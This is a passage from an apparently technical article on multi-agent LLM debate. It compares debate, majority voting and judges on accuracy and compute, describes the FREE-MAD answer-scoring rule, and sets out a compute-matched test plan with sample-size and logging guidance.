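| Answers used | Accuracy after vote and judge | Right answer present among the four |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 76.45% | 83.99% |
| After one round of debate | 77.99% | 85.32% |
| After two rounds | 78.34% | 82.20% |
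| After three rounds | 78.52% | 80.56% |
| After five rounds | 78.22% | 79.26% |

The debate added about two points that the judge could not get from the first answers, but it also used more calls. Four first answers take four calls, while two rounds of debate bring the total to 12 and three rounds bring it to 16. A fairer comparison would give the judge 12 or 16 independent answers.

The last column shows that one round of debate slightly increased the chance that a right answer was available, but later rounds reduced it as the agents converged. This is another reason to save the first answers and those from the next round, so the evaluator has more to choose from.

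Zhao and colleagues also compared debate with a larger vote. Averaged over eight sets of questions, ordinary debate with Qwen3-4B scored 74.79% after three rounds, and a vote among 20 independent answers scored 71.58%. Most of that lead came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. With OLMo-3-7B, debate led by 60.12% to 58.24%, again mostly because of one set of 60 questions, on accounting (66.67% to 56.67%). Debate used fewer calls than the vote, but each revision call also had to process the other agents' replies as input.

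A judge that picks from finished answers also cannot pick a correct one if all the candidates are wrong, as *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) points out. On one set of optimisation problems, agents that debated their two solutions scored 71.0%, while two judges choosing between finished solutions scored 65.0% and 70.0%. Like debate, a retry avoids this limit because it produces new answers.

### Scoring the whole debate

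In *FREE-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement that agents agree. They warn each agent in its prompt that others may be spreading wrong answers, and tell it to find specific errors and not to follow the majority. A script then scores every answer given during the debate.

Each agent adds 20 points to its initial answer. In the next round, an agent that keeps its answer adds another 10 points to it. An agent that switches subtracts 12.5 points from its old answer and adds 15 to its new one. Later rounds count for less because the agents have had more exposure to each other by then.

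In the hill puzzle, agents A and B start with the answer 2, and C starts with 1.5. If A notices the mistake and switches to 1.5, that answer wins by 45 points to 37.5. But if C gives in and switches to 2, as it did in the earlier example, 2 wins by 75 points to 7.5. The rule scores every change of mind as an improvement, so it works only if agents tend to switch for good reasons.

With one round of debate, the method averaged 64.43% and ordinary debate averaged 54.06%. With two rounds, on six sets of 80 questions, the scores were 70.42% and 62.71%, a difference of 37 right answers out of 480. Nearly all of this gain came from the new scoring rule. Ordinary debate with that rule reached 69.17%, while the new prompt with a majority vote reached 62.50%. Part of the benefit may be better tie-breaking, because these teams had four agents and a majority vote chooses arbitrarily when they split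 evenly.

Cui and colleagues compared their method only with other debates, and their token counts leave out everything the agents read. A vote among independent answers could be more accurate with the same compute budget. But the scoring needs no model calls, so anyone with saved debate logs can try it using very little compute.

### A test plan for one team

Suppose a team uses the loop from the worked example. With the same question and message lengths, the token formula gives these rivals:

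| Condition | Set-up | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| The loop | Three agents, three rounds, a judge and at most one retry | About 17,000 |
| Self-consistency | 28 independent answers and a vote | 16,800 |
| Isolated self-correction | Six agents revise alone over three rounds, then vote | 15,600 |
| Debate without an evaluator | Three agents debate for four rounds, then vote | 18,000 |
| Evaluator without debate | The same judge picks one of 16 independent answers | 16,350 |

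The team can generate the 28 independent answers once and give 16 of them to the judge, as long as it counts the shared answers in full toward both conditions' budgets. It should also run the single call with a good prompt. Every condition needs the same models and output limit. If the loop's judge is a stronger model than the debaters, the team should match the conditions on money spent rather than tokens, and add a condition where the stronger model answers alone.

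The number of questions depends on how often two methods differ. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and let δ be the smallest difference in accuracy worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs roughly:

questions = 7.85 × d / δ²

If d is 10% and δ is three points, the test needs about 870 questions, so 1,000 is slightly more than enough. Detecting a two-point difference takes nearly 2,000 questions, and a one-point difference nearly 8,000. Many of the differences between debate and voting described above are about one point, which may be why small studies disagree.

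The value of d is uncertain before the test. It was 4.4% between self-reflection and full reasoning in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, and 19% between debate and self-correction in the higher-temperature run of *The Cost of Consensus*. At 19%, detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,660 questions. A pilot on 200 separate questions would give a rough estimate of d, and the team could also use it to settle the prompts, the judge's cut-off and the output limit. Nothing should change after the pilot. New questions are more useful than repeated runs, because running 333 questions three times reveals little about how the loop would do on other questions.

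The team should log:

- every agent's answer in every round, including the first answers
- each verdict, the judge's reasons and the answer before and after each retry
- tokens read and written, price and waiting time for every call
- replies that the script couldn't read or that hit the output limit

The gold answers stay in a separate file until all five conditions have finished. The team then joins them to the results and counts the changes at each step, with separate counts for debates that ended unanimously. *From Debate to Decision* reports that 14% of debates end in false consensus on average. At that rate, 1,000 questions would produce about 140 false consensuses. If the judge rejected 60% of those, the team would have 84 retries for estimating the repair rate. The margin of error would be about ten points, small enough to distinguish a loop that repairs a third of false consensuses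 from one that repairs almost none.

Suppose the retries correct 36 answers and spoil 12, as in the worked example. The net gain of 24 is too large to attribute to chance, so the retries clearly helped. But if the loop finishes at 82.4% and the 28 independent answers score 83%, there is no reason to keep the loop, which is also slower.

Suppose instead that the loop is right on 65 questions that the vote gets wrong, and the vote is right on 35 that the loop gets wrong. The loop then leads by three points, with a margin of error of about two. That would justify keeping the loop if it also leads the other three methods by more than the margin of error and the extra waiting time is acceptable. If the judge does as well as the loop when given 16 independent answers, the team should keep the judge and drop the debate. If four rounds of debate without the judge do as well as the loop, the team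 should drop the verdicts and retries.
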